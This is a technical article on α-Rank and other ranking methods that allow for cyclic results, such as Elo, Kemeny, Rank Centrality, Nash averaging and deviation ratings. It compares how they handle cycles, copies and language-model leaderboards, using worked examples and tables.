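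Omidshafiei and colleagues use Conley's theorem to connect their ranking to the replicator dynamics, a continuous model of evolution in which strategies with above-average payoffs grow. They prove that every region where these dynamics can stably end up contains at least one Markov-Conley chain. The connection is loose because little is known about how the dynamics behave inside such a region. The researchers call the chains "the most crude (but still meaningful)" approximation. The theorem supports α-Rank's choice of which strategies survive more than the exact shares it gives them.

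### Games with more than one population

When the two sides have different options, as attackers and defenders do, α-Rank gives each side its own population. A state consists of one choice per side, and only one side changes its choice at a time. The mutant and the resident each play against the other side's current choice instead of against each other, and d is the difference between their payoffs.

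These games can have several sink components. In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to go out together, but one prefers the opera and the other the cinema. Both "opera together" and "cinema together" are sink components, since neither person gains by changing plans alone. At infinite α, the population would stay in whichever it reached first, so the ranking would depend on the starting point. A large but finite α leaves a tiny chance of moving between them. α-Rank then gives each shared outing half of the distribution and the two mismatched combinations practically nothing.

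### Rock-paper-scissors and the Nash equilibrium

In plain rock-paper-scissors, each option beats one other by the same amount. The three are interchangeable, so α-Rank gives each a third of the distribution at any α.

Omidshafiei and colleagues also consider a biased version. Paper gains 0.5 from Rock, Rock gains 1 from Scissors, and Scissors gains only 0.1 from Paper, with the loser losing the same amount each time. With these payoffs and 50 individuals, the formula gives the following shares:

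| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 21.3% | 67.7% | 11.0% |
| 1 | 19.2% | 66.8% | 14.0% |
| 10 | 31.7% | 36.6% | 31.7% |
| 100 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Paper leads at moderate α because Scissors, the only option that beats it, does so narrowly. At α = 1, a Scissors mutant takes over a Paper population 18% of the time, compared with 63% for a Paper mutant in a Rock population and 86% for a Rock mutant in a Scissors population. The population therefore spends the most time on Paper. As α grows, all three takeovers become almost certain, and the shares return to a third each.

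The Nash equilibrium of this game is very different. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player, possibly random, such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game, both players choose Rock 1/16 of the time, Paper 5/8 and Scissors 5/16. Every option has an average payoff of zero against this mixture. For example, Rock's average loss to Paper (0.5 × 5/8) equals its average gain from Scissors (1 × 5/16).

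The comparison shows why Omidshafiei and colleagues call α-Rank "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The equal shares mean that whichever of the three options a population uses, one of the others can completely displace it. They are not advice to choose each option a third of the time. An opponent who always played Rock against that mixture would gain an average of 1/6 per game. Finding a mixture that no opponent can exploit requires the sizes of the wins, which α-Rank discards at large α.

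Omidshafiei and colleagues give several reasons for not using the Nash equilibrium. It is hard to compute in general, a game may have several equilibria with no obvious way to choose between them, and populations that keep adapting often cycle without ever reaching one. The first two reasons matter less for an ordinary win-rate matrix than for games with three or more players, or with payoffs that do not cancel out. In a win-rate matrix, one side's win is the other's loss, so an equilibrium is easy to compute, and Balduzzi and colleagues had already found a way to select a single one for their own ranking method, Nash averaging. The third reason still applies, but it matters only to someone who wants to know how a changing population behaves.

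### What the original experiments found

Omidshafiei and colleagues first applied α-Rank to seven versions of AlphaGo, which used different combinations of random playouts and AlphaGo's two networks. α-Rank assigned all the probability to the version with all three components. The other six tied at zero, so α-Rank identified the best agent but did not order the rest. The seven versions formed no cycle, unlike the trio of two AlphaGo variants and Zen, and any method that puts a Condorcet winner first would have chosen the same version.

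An earlier method of analysing such tables displayed the replicator dynamics for three agents at a time, which meant inspecting 35 diagrams for the seven versions. The next test would have needed 27,720. It used 56 snapshots of AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess by playing itself, taken at different points in its training. The highest scores were:

| snapshot, by share of training completed | score |
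|---|---|
| 99.4% | 0.39 |
| 93.9% | 0.22 |
| 98.7% | 0.19 |
| 94.7% | 0.14 |
| 86.4% | 0.05 |
| 88.8% | 0.01 |

The last snapshot ranked first, as expected if training generally helps. It did not have all the probability at large α, as it would have if it had beaten every other snapshot, so at least one earlier snapshot must have matched or beaten it in the recorded games. The snapshot from 86.4% of the way through training ranked fifth, ahead of those from 88.8%, 90.3% and 93.3%. This could mean that later versions struggled against its style, though sampling error in the win rates could also affect which snapshots appear in the sink component.

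Omidshafiei and colleagues compared these results with a Nash equilibrium computed at each stage of training. Both methods gave nearly all the weight to recent snapshots, but they ranked some individual snapshots differently. Under both, some older snapshots whose weight had dropped to zero regained some as training added new opponents.

Cycles were far more common in the third test, which used ten agents that play simulated football in teams of two. At large α, six agents scored 0.42, 0.17, 0.16, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.04, and the other four scored zero. The top three were the ones that the creators of the football environment had identified as strongest, but α-Rank also gave three others scores above zero.

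The version with several populations was tested on two simplified forms of poker. In Kuhn poker, each player could choose from four strategies, taken from successive rounds of a training procedure in which each new strategy is an approximate best response to the earlier ones. That gave 64 combinations for three players and 256 for four. The combination in which everyone used the latest strategy ranked second with three players and fifth with four. In the four-player game, the best combination scored only 0.08, so no single combination stood out. In Leduc poker, one of the nine combinations received the entire score.

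These experiments illustrate α-Rank but do not check its rankings against an independent standard. The closest they come is AlphaZero's training time, and a later snapshot is not necessarily stronger. Tang and colleagues tested Elo by forecasting, but these experiments do not test α-Rank that way. α-Rank produces shares of time, which do not translate into predicted win rates for particular matches.

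### Later uses, including language models

Outside board games, *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (Koliou and Vouros, 2025) used α-Rank to find stable combinations of playing styles for agents that work together to colour a graph. *From Competition to Centralization* (2024) applied it to the auctions in which companies compete to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions, and reported that the sweep over α became computationally demanding as the game grew.

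Few studies have applied α-Rank to language models. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare search algorithms written by a language model with 15 established ones. α-Rank ranked 16 algorithms separately in each of more than 400 games. Soft Condorcet Optimization then treated each game's ranking as a ballot and combined the ballots into one score per algorithm. The new algorithms outranked PUCT, a standard algorithm, in 65% of the training games, 62% of a set of unseen games and 70% of a set of synthetic ones. They were about level with it, at 53%, in games where all the algorithms relied on the same trained neural networks.

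This design uses α-Rank only for cycles within a game, and it avoids adding payoffs that have different scales. It also discards a good deal of information. At large α, a ballot records which algorithms survive in a game but not how decisively they won, and it records little about the order of the algorithms that did not survive.

Huynh and colleagues studied cooperation among five production language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, using rare mutations, logistic copying and fixation probabilities, as α-Rank does. Groups of six players contributed to a shared pool over ten rounds, and if the pool missed its target, a catastrophe might destroy everyone's savings. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, because the lowest contributor in a group always does better than its partners unless everyone loses everything.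 In a population of 30 that formed random groups, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk of catastrophe was moderate or high.

Population size changed the winner because payoffs in this game depend on the mix of models in each group. In the single-population form of α-Rank, a mutant's advantage over a resident doesn't depend on the number of mutants, so population size affects how sharply the ranking favours better models but not whether the mutant or the resident has the advantage.

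*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) used a Moran process, another standard model of evolution in a finite population. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) used replicator dynamics. Both papers studied which kinds of behaviour spread among language-model agents, and neither aimed to rank models by quality.

The closest use to a language-model leaderboard is by Bailey (2025), in *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*. Agents built on two models, Qwen3-30b and o4-mini, took part in long discussions about carbon markets. Some had a memory, some could search the web, and some could rewrite parts of their own prompts between rounds. They then answered a common set of questions, and GPT-4.1 chose the better answer in each pair. Bailey scored the results with Elo, a Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties, and a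 version of α-Rank. The o4-mini agents scored as follows, with 1 as the average Bradley-Terry strength:

| o4-mini agent | Elo | Bradley-Terry strength | α-Rank share |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | 1094 | 0.52 | 0% |
| memory | 1170 | 0.95 | 25.0% |
| memory, web | 1204 | 0.89 | 1.6% |
| memory, rewriting | 1234 | 1.26 | 26.3% |
| memory, rewriting, web | 1278 | 1.38 | 47.1% |

Elo, Bradley-Terry and α-Rank all give the top two places to the agents that could rewrite their prompts. They disagree about whether the agent with only memory ranks above the one that also had web search. Elo rates the web-search agent 34 points higher, while α-Rank gives it almost none of the distribution and gives the memory-only agent a quarter. Bradley-Terry also puts the memory-only agent ahead, and it cannot represent cycles, so a cycle is not needed to explain the reversal. But the two agents differ much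 more in α-Rank share than in Bradley-Terry strength, which shows how strongly α-Rank can separate agents that are close on other measures.

Unlike the original, Bailey's version also replaces takeovers by a mutant with individual switches towards better replies, and treats the two sides of a match as separate players. In each of the other two tournaments, two agents shared the distribution equally. These splits are more likely to come from near-ties, or from small differences between the results recorded for each side of a match, than from cycles or specialised niches, which is how Bailey interprets a divided distribution. A cycle of majority wins needs at least three agents.

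## Which other rankings allow for cycles?

Statisticians, economists and mathematicians worked on cyclic results for decades before α-Rank, mostly with elections and sports tournaments in mind. Depending on the method, the output is a full order, a set of winners, a mixture of competitors, or a prediction for each pair. We can compare the methods on the version of the four-model example in which D wins 60% of its games against C. In that version, A beats B and D, B beats C and D, C beats only A, and D beats only C.

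| method | output | answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | number of opponents beaten | A 2, B 2, C 1, D 1 |
| top cycle | winning set | A, B, C, D |
| Slater, Kemeny, Ranked Pairs | order | A-B-D-C |
| winner stays on | shares of time | A 40%, B 30%, C 20%, D 10% |
| maximal lottery | mixture | A, B and C a third each |

### Orders that contradict few results

Copeland's method counts how many opponents each competitor beats. It is quick to compute and always puts a Condorcet winner first. Brandt and colleagues note that every member of the top cycle also scores higher than everyone outside it. But the method leaves many ties, and a 51% win counts as much as a 99% one.

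Slater's method picks the order that contradicts the fewest pairings, and Kemeny's picks the order that contradicts the fewest individual games. In the small tournament both give A-B-D-C, which contradicts only C's narrow win over A. An example by Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, separates them. If we divide their log-odds by ten, which makes the win rates more realistic and changes neither answer, the results are:

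| winner | loser | win rate |
|---|---|---|
| R | P | 92% |
| P | Q | 82% |
| P | S | 69% |
| S | R | 65% |
| Q | R | 62% |
| Q | S | 55% |

Slater's order, P-Q-S-R, contradicts only one result, but that result is R's 92% win rate against P, the most lopsided in the table. Kemeny's order, R-P-Q-S, contradicts two much closer results.

Ranked Pairs, a voting rule that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the pairings from the most lopsided to the closest and accepts each result unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here it accepts R's win over P and P's wins over Q and S, rejects the two wins over R, and gives the same order as Kemeny. The two rules can disagree because several small margins can outweigh a large one under Kemeny. If R beat P only 75% of the time, that win would be 25 points above even, less than the combined 27 points of the two wins over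 R. Kemeny would then give P-Q-S-R, while Ranked Pairs would keep R in first place.

When the margins in a cycle are equal, none of these rules can break it. In the original four-model table, A-B-C-D, B-C-A-D and C-A-B-D tie under both Slater and Kemeny, and Ranked Pairs needs a tie-break among the three 55% wins. Choosing one of the three orders for a leaderboard would therefore be arbitrary.

Kemeny orders are also hard to compute. The general problem is NP-hard, and the standard exact algorithm takes roughly twice as long for each competitor added. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, approximate the Kemeny order by giving each competitor a score and minimising a smooth count of the contradicted results:

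penalty = sum over all pairs of (X's wins over Y) / (1 + e^((X's score − Y's score)/τ))

The penalty for a win is almost 0 if the winner's score is far above the loser's, and almost 1 if it is far below. The constant τ sets how sharply the penalty changes between the two. In Bradley-Terry, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the win's predicted probability, so it has no upper limit.

This difference matters for Condorcet winners. Suppose two voters rank X-Y-Z and three rank Z-X-Y. Z is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. But X beats Y by five to nothing, so X wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and Z wins only 6, and an Elo-style score puts X first. Lanctot and colleagues prove that their method avoids this mistake, because a Condorcet winner has the highest score allowed when the penalty is as low as possible. Raising the Condorcet winner's score lowers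 the penalty for its wins and raises the penalty for its losses at the same rate, and it has more wins than losses against every opponent, so the total penalty falls.

The theorem applies to the lowest possible penalty, but gradient descent, the usual fitting procedure, may not find it. On groups of elections and other preference data with up to 500 options, gradient descent put the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of the cases that had one. With more than 500 options, it did so in only 56%. A variant with a different penalty always converges, but it loses the guarantee and puts X first in the example. For up to ten options, where the researchers could compute the exact Kemeny order, the approximation disagreed with that order on at most 4.3% of pairs on average.

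They also tried to predict the results of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, using 31,049 games among 52,958 people. In games not used for fitting, Soft Condorcet Optimization got an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players wrong, compared with 8.34 for both Elo and Copeland. This is a small gain, and the data are far sparser than a language-model leaderboard's. In simulations, the method had its clearest advantage when at least 59% of the pairs had never met. If the best competitors form a cycle, the theorem does not apply, and the method still produces a single order.

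### The winner stays on

Jean-François Laslier's Markov method, published in 1996, ranks competitors by how long each would stay on in a contest where the winner of each game plays the next challenger. The method assumes that challengers arrive at random and that whichever competitor wins most games between the two wins every time. With n competitors, if X is the current winner, Y replaces it with probability 1/(n − 1) per game if Y usually beats X, and 0 otherwise.

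Single-population α-Rank works the same way at infinite α, with mutants as the random challengers and the better model always taking over. The population moves from X to Y with probability 1/(n − 1) if Y beats X and zero if Y loses, the rule that *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021) uses in a worked example. If there are no ties, the two methods have identical Markov chains and so give the same ranking. For a tournament with the same pattern of wins as the one above, Brandt and colleagues calculate that the Markov method gives shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the same as α-Rank.

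The ranking is older still, and predates its evolutionary interpretation by fifty years. In 1969, H. E. Daniels proposed "fair scores", which John Moon and Norman Pullman recast as bets the next year. As *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) explains, the loser of each match pays the winner an amount that depends only on the loser, and these amounts are fair if a bettor who backed any one competitor throughout the tournament would break even. In the small tournament, A pays 40 for its loss to C and collects 30 from B and 10 from D. α-Rank's shares obey the same break-even condition at very large α.

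The equivalence does not hold if there are ties. *Alternative versions of the global competitive industrial performance ranking* (2016) describes a version of the winner-stays method in which the challenger always takes the title after a draw. In α-Rank, a mutant that is exactly level with the population takes over with a probability of only 1/m, where m is the population size. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) sets this probability to a half. These choices can affect the result when rounding turns near-ties in a table into exact ties.

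Because the rankings are the same, results about the Markov method also apply to α-Rank. *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* (2015) proves that the competitor the method ranks first beats at least half of its opponents. That competitor always keeps first place if its results improve. A less welcome property is how much a win against the leader counts. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* gives an example with five teams, V to Z, in which each team beats every team later in the alphabet, except that Z beats V.

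| team | wins | Bradley-Terry strength | winner-stays share |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 3 | 7.57 | 42.9% |
| W | 3 | 7.57 | 28.6% |
| X | 2 | 2.75 | 9.5% |
| Y | 1 | 1.00 | 4.8% |
| Z | 1 | 1.00 | 14.3% |

Z finishes above X even though it lost three of its four matches, including one to X. Its only win was against V, which holds the table longer than any other team and which only Z can remove. This ranking is sensible for someone who expects to face V, but surprising for a sports league.

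α-Rank does add something to the older method. It has a version for moderate α that takes margins into account, it handles games in which the sides have different options, and Omidshafiei and colleagues connect it to the replicator dynamics. For a plain win-rate matrix at large α, though, a reader does not need to accept anything about evolving populations to use or criticise the ranking.

### Keeping the size of each win

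Rank Centrality, which Sahand Negahban, Sewoong Oh and Devavrat Shah published in 2012, accounts for upsets by letting the challenger replace the current player with a probability equal to the challenger's actual win rate. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* identifies Rank Centrality as the fair-bets method applied to proportions of wins.

If win rates are additive, the time that each competitor holds the table is exactly proportional to its Bradley-Terry strength. Suppose X and Y have strengths x and y and hold the table for x and y units of time. X loses it to Y at a rate of x × y/(x + y), and Y loses it to X at a rate of y × x/(x + y). These are equal, so every pair is in balance. If win rates are not additive, the two methods give different answers, but the difference can be small. For the original four-model table, in which D loses to everyone, the shares are:

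| | winner stays, majority decides | Rank Centrality | Bradley-Terry strength, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3% | 33.9% | 35.3% |
| B | 33.3% | 28.7% | 28.5% |
| C | 33.3% | 27.0% | 25.5% |
| D | 0% | 10.4% | 10.7% |

Rank Centrality uses a Markov chain, as α-Rank does, yet its result is close to that of the Elo-style score. α-Rank's large difference at large α therefore comes from discarding the size of each win. Rank Centrality also has a practical advantage over Bradley-Terry. Because it uses proportions, scheduling ten times as many games between A and C would not change its shares if every win rate stayed the same.

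### A game between two rankers

Another approach uses a game in which two people each name a model without knowing the other's choice. The person with the worse model gives the other either one point or an amount equal to the margin between the two models. A maximal lottery, which is the same idea as the von Neumann winner, is an equilibrium of this game. It is a mixture of models that no single model beats on average. Germain Kreweras first studied such lotteries in 1965, and Balduzzi and colleagues built Nash averaging on them in 2018.

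If only the majority result counts and there are no ties, exactly one such mixture exists, and the models with a positive weight form the "bipartisan set". In the small tournament these are A, B and C. D belongs to the top cycle but gets no weight, because B beats both D and the only model that D beats. The bipartisan set excludes more models than the top cycle does. It contains half of the competitors on average when coin flips decide every pairing, according to *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018).

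When margins count, a cycle of three has a simple solution. Suppose X beats Y by a margin of a, Y beats Z by b and Z beats X by c. In equilibrium, each model must break even against the mixture:

- X: a × (Y's weight) = c × (Z's weight)
- Y: b × (Z's weight) = a × (X's weight)
- Z: c × (X's weight) = b × (Y's weight)

The weights of X, Y and Z are therefore in the ratio b : c : a, so each model's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the cycle of Go programs, the position-evaluating AlphaGo variant scored 20 points above even against the move-proposing variant, the move-proposing variant scored 50 above even against Zen, and Zen scored 10 above even against the position-evaluating variant. The position-evaluating variant gets 50/80 of the weight, or 62.5%, Zen gets 25%, and the move-proposing variant gets 12.5%.

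A program's weight can fall when its results improve, so the weights don't measure strength. If the position-evaluating variant improved and beat the move-proposing one 90% of the time instead of 70%, its weight would fall to 50% and Zen's would rise to 40%. Zen would gain weight because it counters the improved variant. For this reason, Brandt and colleagues warn against picking the model with the largest weight.

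Nash averaging avoids this problem by giving each model a rating equal to its average payoff against the equilibrium mixture. It outputs both the mixture and the ratings. If several equilibria exist, it uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Every model in the mixture gets a rating of zero, so the ratings can't rank those models against each other. A model outside the mixture gets at most zero. In the small tournament, A, B and C tie, and D ranks below them because it wins only a third of its games against the mixture.

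### Ratings that ignore copies

The main argument for these equilibrium methods concerns clones, which are copies of a competitor with the same results against everyone. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating clone invariant if adding a clone gives it the original's rating and leaves all other ratings unchanged. Average win rates fail this test because adding copies of a weak model helps whichever competitor beats that model most reliably. Elo-style scores fail for the same reason. α-Rank also fails, because copies distort the time its evolutionary process spends on each model. Nash averaging passes because an equilibrium mixture can divide a model's weight among its copies without changing what any opponent faces.

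Copied prompts can be as much of a problem as copied models. Anyone can submit the same prompt to an arena many times, or submit many prompts that test the same skill. A model-against-model table has already averaged over the prompts, so no method that starts from it can detect the repetition. Voting methods, which treat prompts as votes, don't help either. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that some voting rules ignore cloned candidates, but a rule that ignored repeated votes would defeat the purpose of voting.

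One solution is to add a player who chooses the prompt or task. In the simplest such game, one player chooses a model and the other chooses a task to make it fail, but this rates every model on the tasks that are hardest for it. Marris and colleagues prefer three players. Two choose models and compete for the better result, while the third chooses a task and scores higher the further apart the two results are. Because the third player's interests are not opposed to everyone else's, the game is not zero-sum and may have many Nash equilibria with different ratings. These equilibria can be very hard to find.

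Deviation ratings therefore use a weaker concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over the players' combined choices under which no player would gain, on average, by ignoring it and always making the same choice. A model's rating is the average gain from always choosing that model instead, which is zero or negative in equilibrium. To select one set of ratings, the algorithm makes the largest gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings it cannot lower further, and repeats this for the rest. Each step is a linear program, a standard and tractable type of problem. The ratings always exist and are unique, and adding copies of a model does not change them. In two-player zero-sum games, they differ from Nash averaging only by a constant.

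Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to results from LiveBench, a benchmark of 18 language-model tasks. Elo gave almost the same ratings as plain averages, but under deviation ratings GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro shared first place. Each did especially well at something, such as summarising for Gemini and a word-grouping puzzle for GPT-4o. The tie fairly reflects these different strengths, but anyone who needs to choose one model still has to decide which tasks matter.

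Deviation ratings also gave better results in a simulation of model development, in which the researchers repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter of a population of game-playing policies with new random ones. In a zero-sum game, both deviation ratings and plain averages moved the population closer to equilibrium, but in a game that was not zero-sum, only deviation ratings did. However, closeness to equilibrium is a measure that suits an equilibrium-based method, and the policies' average payoffs did not show the same advantage.

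### What happens when developers chase the score?

Liu and colleagues also simulated how a rating might shape the models that developers build. Each simulated model had its own level of competence in each of several skills, and each prompt tested a mixture of those skills. At every step, a developer added a new model designed to get the highest rating. In half of the experiments, a user also added whichever of 64 random prompts best separated the existing models.

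When the developer optimised for Elo, the models became narrower. A score based on average performance rises fastest when a model improves at the skill the prompts test most, so each new model improved mainly at that skill. Adding prompts made this worse, because the prompts that best separated the models tested the skill where they already differed most. When developers and users optimised for equilibrium ratings instead, the models' skills stayed diverse over 32 trials. Once the leading models were equally good at a skill, prompts that tested it no longer separated them, and other skills mattered more.

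This is a good argument against letting the prompt mix steer development, but it has little to do with cycles. In the simulation, one model's advantage over another is the difference between their skills, weighted by the prompt. Averaging over all prompts gives each model a single score, and the advantage is the difference between two such scores, so the models can never form a cycle. Elo represents the averages correctly, and the narrowing comes from the choice of what to average.

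The team tested the method on 500 real prompts from Arena-Hard, a set chosen to separate strong models, using answers from 17 language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of models eight times on each prompt, for a total of more than half a million judgements. The first ranking, based on a Nash equilibrium, was close to Elo's, with a few models one or two places higher or lower. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. It had fallen well down the Elo ranking with 250 copies, but was still first in the Nash equilibrium ranking with 500. A second version of the method, based on a coarse correlated equilibrium, ranked it joint first with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

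This stability depends on how the method selects an equilibrium. The usual choice is the most even mixture, which counts each copy as a separate option. If a player has one option A and nine copies of B, an even mixture gives B 90% of the weight. Liu and colleagues instead use a new measure of evenness that treats similar options as one. When they went back to the usual measure, the copied prompts changed the rankings again. The guarantee covers only exact copies, though near-copies had a gradual effect.

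The experiment shows that the method ignores copies, as the mathematics requires. It gives much weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because the only judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also came first, and language models can prefer their own answers. The researchers caution against treating the results as an objective assessment. No choice of equilibrium can remove a bias that is present in every cell of the table. Ignoring copies is appropriate when someone repeats a prompt to manipulate the leaderboard, but it discards information about demand when a prompt recurs because many people need that kind of help.

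### Several numbers for each competitor

All of the methods so far summarise the win-rate matrix. Another group of models predicts it, using several numbers per competitor so that the predictions can contain cycles. In the simplest version, competitor i has two numbers, xᵢ and yᵢ, and

log-odds of i beating j = xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ

Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every y equals 1, which leaves xᵢ − xⱼ. If we draw each competitor as an arrow from the origin to (x, y), then i beats j when the shorter turn from i's arrow to j's is anticlockwise. Three arrows of equal length, spaced evenly around a circle, give rock-paper-scissors. Liu, Chen and Yan note that this is the simplest form of the blade-chest model, which Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed in 2016. In that model, a player's blade number describes how it attacks, and its chest number describes how exposed it is.

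Two numbers per model are too few for the original four-model table, in which D loses to A, B and C. The arrows of three competitors in a cycle surround the origin, so no fourth arrow can be on the losing side of all three. Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced together with Nash averaging, solves this by adding an ordinary score to the cyclic term. If A, B and C have equal ordinary scores and D's is about 200 Elo points lower, two further numbers per model are enough to reproduce all six win rates exactly. But this uses twelve numbers to describe six, so the perfect fit is not evidence that the method is right. General preference models extend the idea to individual answers. A neural network assigns several numbers to each answer, and these determine which of two answers a judge is likely to prefer.

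These models predict a result for every pair, but a leaderboard also requires a way to turn those predictions into a list. For the two-number model, Liu, Chen and Yan found a fast method that always produces the most likely order. It adds one more arrow that makes all the arrows sum to zero, sorts them by angle, and starts the list just after the added arrow. They tested it on 3,600 small tables from Arena-Hard, each with seven systems, five questions and a language model as judge. Two numbers per system captured 89.2% of the variation in the log-odds, measured by squared size. This doesn't show that cycles were important, because a perfectly additive table would score 100%. In the tables that contained a cycle, the resulting orders fell short of the best possible one by 44% less than a ranking by Borda count, a rule based on total support.

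Singh and Davidov, who split a table of margins into an orderly part and a circular part, limit the number of extra parameters differently. For 129 language models, the circular part alone has 8,128 free numbers, so they look for the shortest list of three-way cycles that accounts for it. The result is an order and a list of the trios for which that order is misleading, which may be easier to act on than a set of coordinates. The method assumes that the departures from additivity come from a few three-way cycles, so a table with small departures everywhere would not have a short list.

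## When do the two kinds of ranking disagree, and which is more stable?

Elo-style scores and α-Rank can disagree only if there are two models that each do better than the other against some opponent; otherwise they give the same order. Neither method is more stable in every respect. Adding a weak model can change the leader of an Elo leaderboard without affecting α-Rank at large α. A shift of a few points in one close head-to-head result can overturn the α-Rank ranking and barely move the Elo scores.

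### Where the two orders must agree

If d is X's payoff minus Y's and m is the population size, an X mutant is e^((m−1)αd) times as likely to take over a Y population as a Y mutant is to take over an X population.

Now suppose payoff differences are additive, meaning each model has a score s and d is always X's score minus Y's. If payoffs are win rates and three models have scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the first beats the second 55% of the time, the second beats the third 55% of the time, and the first beats the third 60% of the time.

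Suppose also that each model's share of time is proportional to e^((m−1)αs). X's share is then e^((m−1)αd) times Y's. A Y population is also e^((m−1)αd) times as likely to switch to X as an X population is to switch to Y, so the two factors cancel and the flows between X and Y are equal. If this holds for every pair, each model's total inflow equals its total outflow, so these shares are the stationary distribution. A chain with this pairwise balance is called reversible. The shares rise exponentially with the score, so α-Rank orders the models by score. With 50 individuals and α = 0.1, the three models get about 50%, 31% and 19%. In a balanced round robin, a higher score also means more total wins, and so a higher Elo-style score.

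Elo assumes that log-odds are additive, which is not quite the same as additive win rates. Agreement still holds, because it needs only a weaker condition: X beats Y, and X does at least as well as Y against every third model. Let x and y be the shares of X and Y, and define four chances of replacement:

- p is the chance that Y replaces X
- q is the chance that X replaces Y, which is larger than p
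- a is the total chance that third models replace X
- b is the total chance that third models replace Y, which is at least a

In the stationary distribution, the flow from third models into X must equal x(a + p) − yq, and the flow from third models into Y must equal y(b + q) − xp. Third models give way to X at least as readily as to Y, so the flow into X is at least as large. Rearranging gives

x(a + 2p) ≥ y(b + 2q)

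Since a + 2p is smaller than b + 2q, x must be larger than y. When log-odds are additive, a model with a higher score has a better win rate against every opponent, so every pair meets the condition. α-Rank then reproduces the Elo order at any finite α above zero.

The two methods can give the same numbers at one setting. If d is the log-odds of the mutant beating the resident, the population size is two and α = 1, then the fixation probability equals the win rate. α-Rank then becomes Rank Centrality, described in the previous section, and its shares equal the Bradley-Terry strengths when log-odds are additive.

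### How the orders come apart

If every pair plays equally often, α-Rank at very small α agrees with Elo on any table, even one with cycles. For n models, each share is then approximately

1/n + (m − 1)α × (total margin) / n²

where the total margin adds up the model's win rate minus its loss rate against each opponent. This is the order by average win rate, which is also the Elo order. Disagreement appears only as α grows, because results against a model count for less when the population rarely uses that model.

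In a three-player example from Bertrand and colleagues, the α-Rank order changes with α even though the players form no cycle. A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. Elo-style scores put B 92 points above A. With 50 individuals, α-Rank also puts B first while α is below about 0.68, but above that value A leads. At α = 1 the shares are 57% for A, 42% for B and 1% for C, and at very large α A's share is 100%. B's advantage comes entirely from beating C, which has almost disappeared from the population at these higher values of α.

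Whether that is an improvement depends on whether C is a realistic opponent. α-Rank treats a model that others easily replace as one nobody will field. Elo counts every model in the schedule, including those entered only to fill the table. In the original four-model example, the Elo order A-B-C-D depended on results against D. Suppose we add a fifth model that loses to A, B and D 60% of the time and to C 95% of the time. C then has the most wins and moves to the top of the Elo list. At large α, α-Rank still reports a three-way tie among A, B and C, because a model that loses to every member of the top cycle cannot affect the shares within it.

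The two methods also respond differently to how often each pair plays. Playing A against C ten times as often as any other pair was enough to give C the highest Elo-style score. α-Rank uses one win rate per pair, so the extra games only make that win rate more precise.

### What happens when someone adds a copy?

α-Rank loses its advantage when the added model belongs to the top cycle. Take rock-paper-scissors, in which each option always beats one other, and add a second Rock. At large α, each Rock gives way only to Paper and gains only from Scissors, so each Rock has the same share as Scissors. Paper gains from both Rocks and gives way only to Scissors, so its share is twice as large. The three-way tie becomes two fifths for Paper and one fifth each for Scissors and the two Rocks.

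The Elo-style scores also put Paper first. The table sets Rock's score at zero:

| | α-Rank, one Rock | α-Rank, two Rocks | α-Rank, ten Rocks | Elo, two Rocks | Elo, ten Rocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 33.3% | 40% | 47.6% | +92 | +384 |
| each Rock | 33.3% | 20% | 4.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors | 33.3% | 20% | 4.8% | −92 | −384 |

With two Rocks, the Elo scores imply that Paper beats Scissors 74% of the time, although Paper always loses to Scissors. As the number of Rocks grows, Paper's α-Rank share approaches one half, while its Elo lead grows without limit. However many Rocks there are, the equilibrium mixture gives a third of its weight to Paper, a third to Scissors and a third to the Rocks combined.

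In the four-model example, α-Rank is more sensitive to added copies than the Elo-style scores are. One exact copy of A changes α-Rank's three-way tie to 40% for C and 20% each for A, its copy and B, because C beats both versions of A. In the Elo-style scores, A stays first until there are seven copies. Each copy adds 0.55 wins per round of games for C and 0.50 for A, but A starts 0.30 wins ahead.

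Near-copies are a more realistic concern, since developers often enter several versions of one model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which many slightly weaker near-copies raised a model's position in a ranking by average win rate. Under α-Rank, adding a near-copy can instead lower the model's position. If A narrowly beats its near-copy, and the near-copy otherwise beats and loses to the same models as A, then A falls from joint first to second, with shares at large α of 40% for C, 30% for A, 20% for B and 10% for the near-copy.

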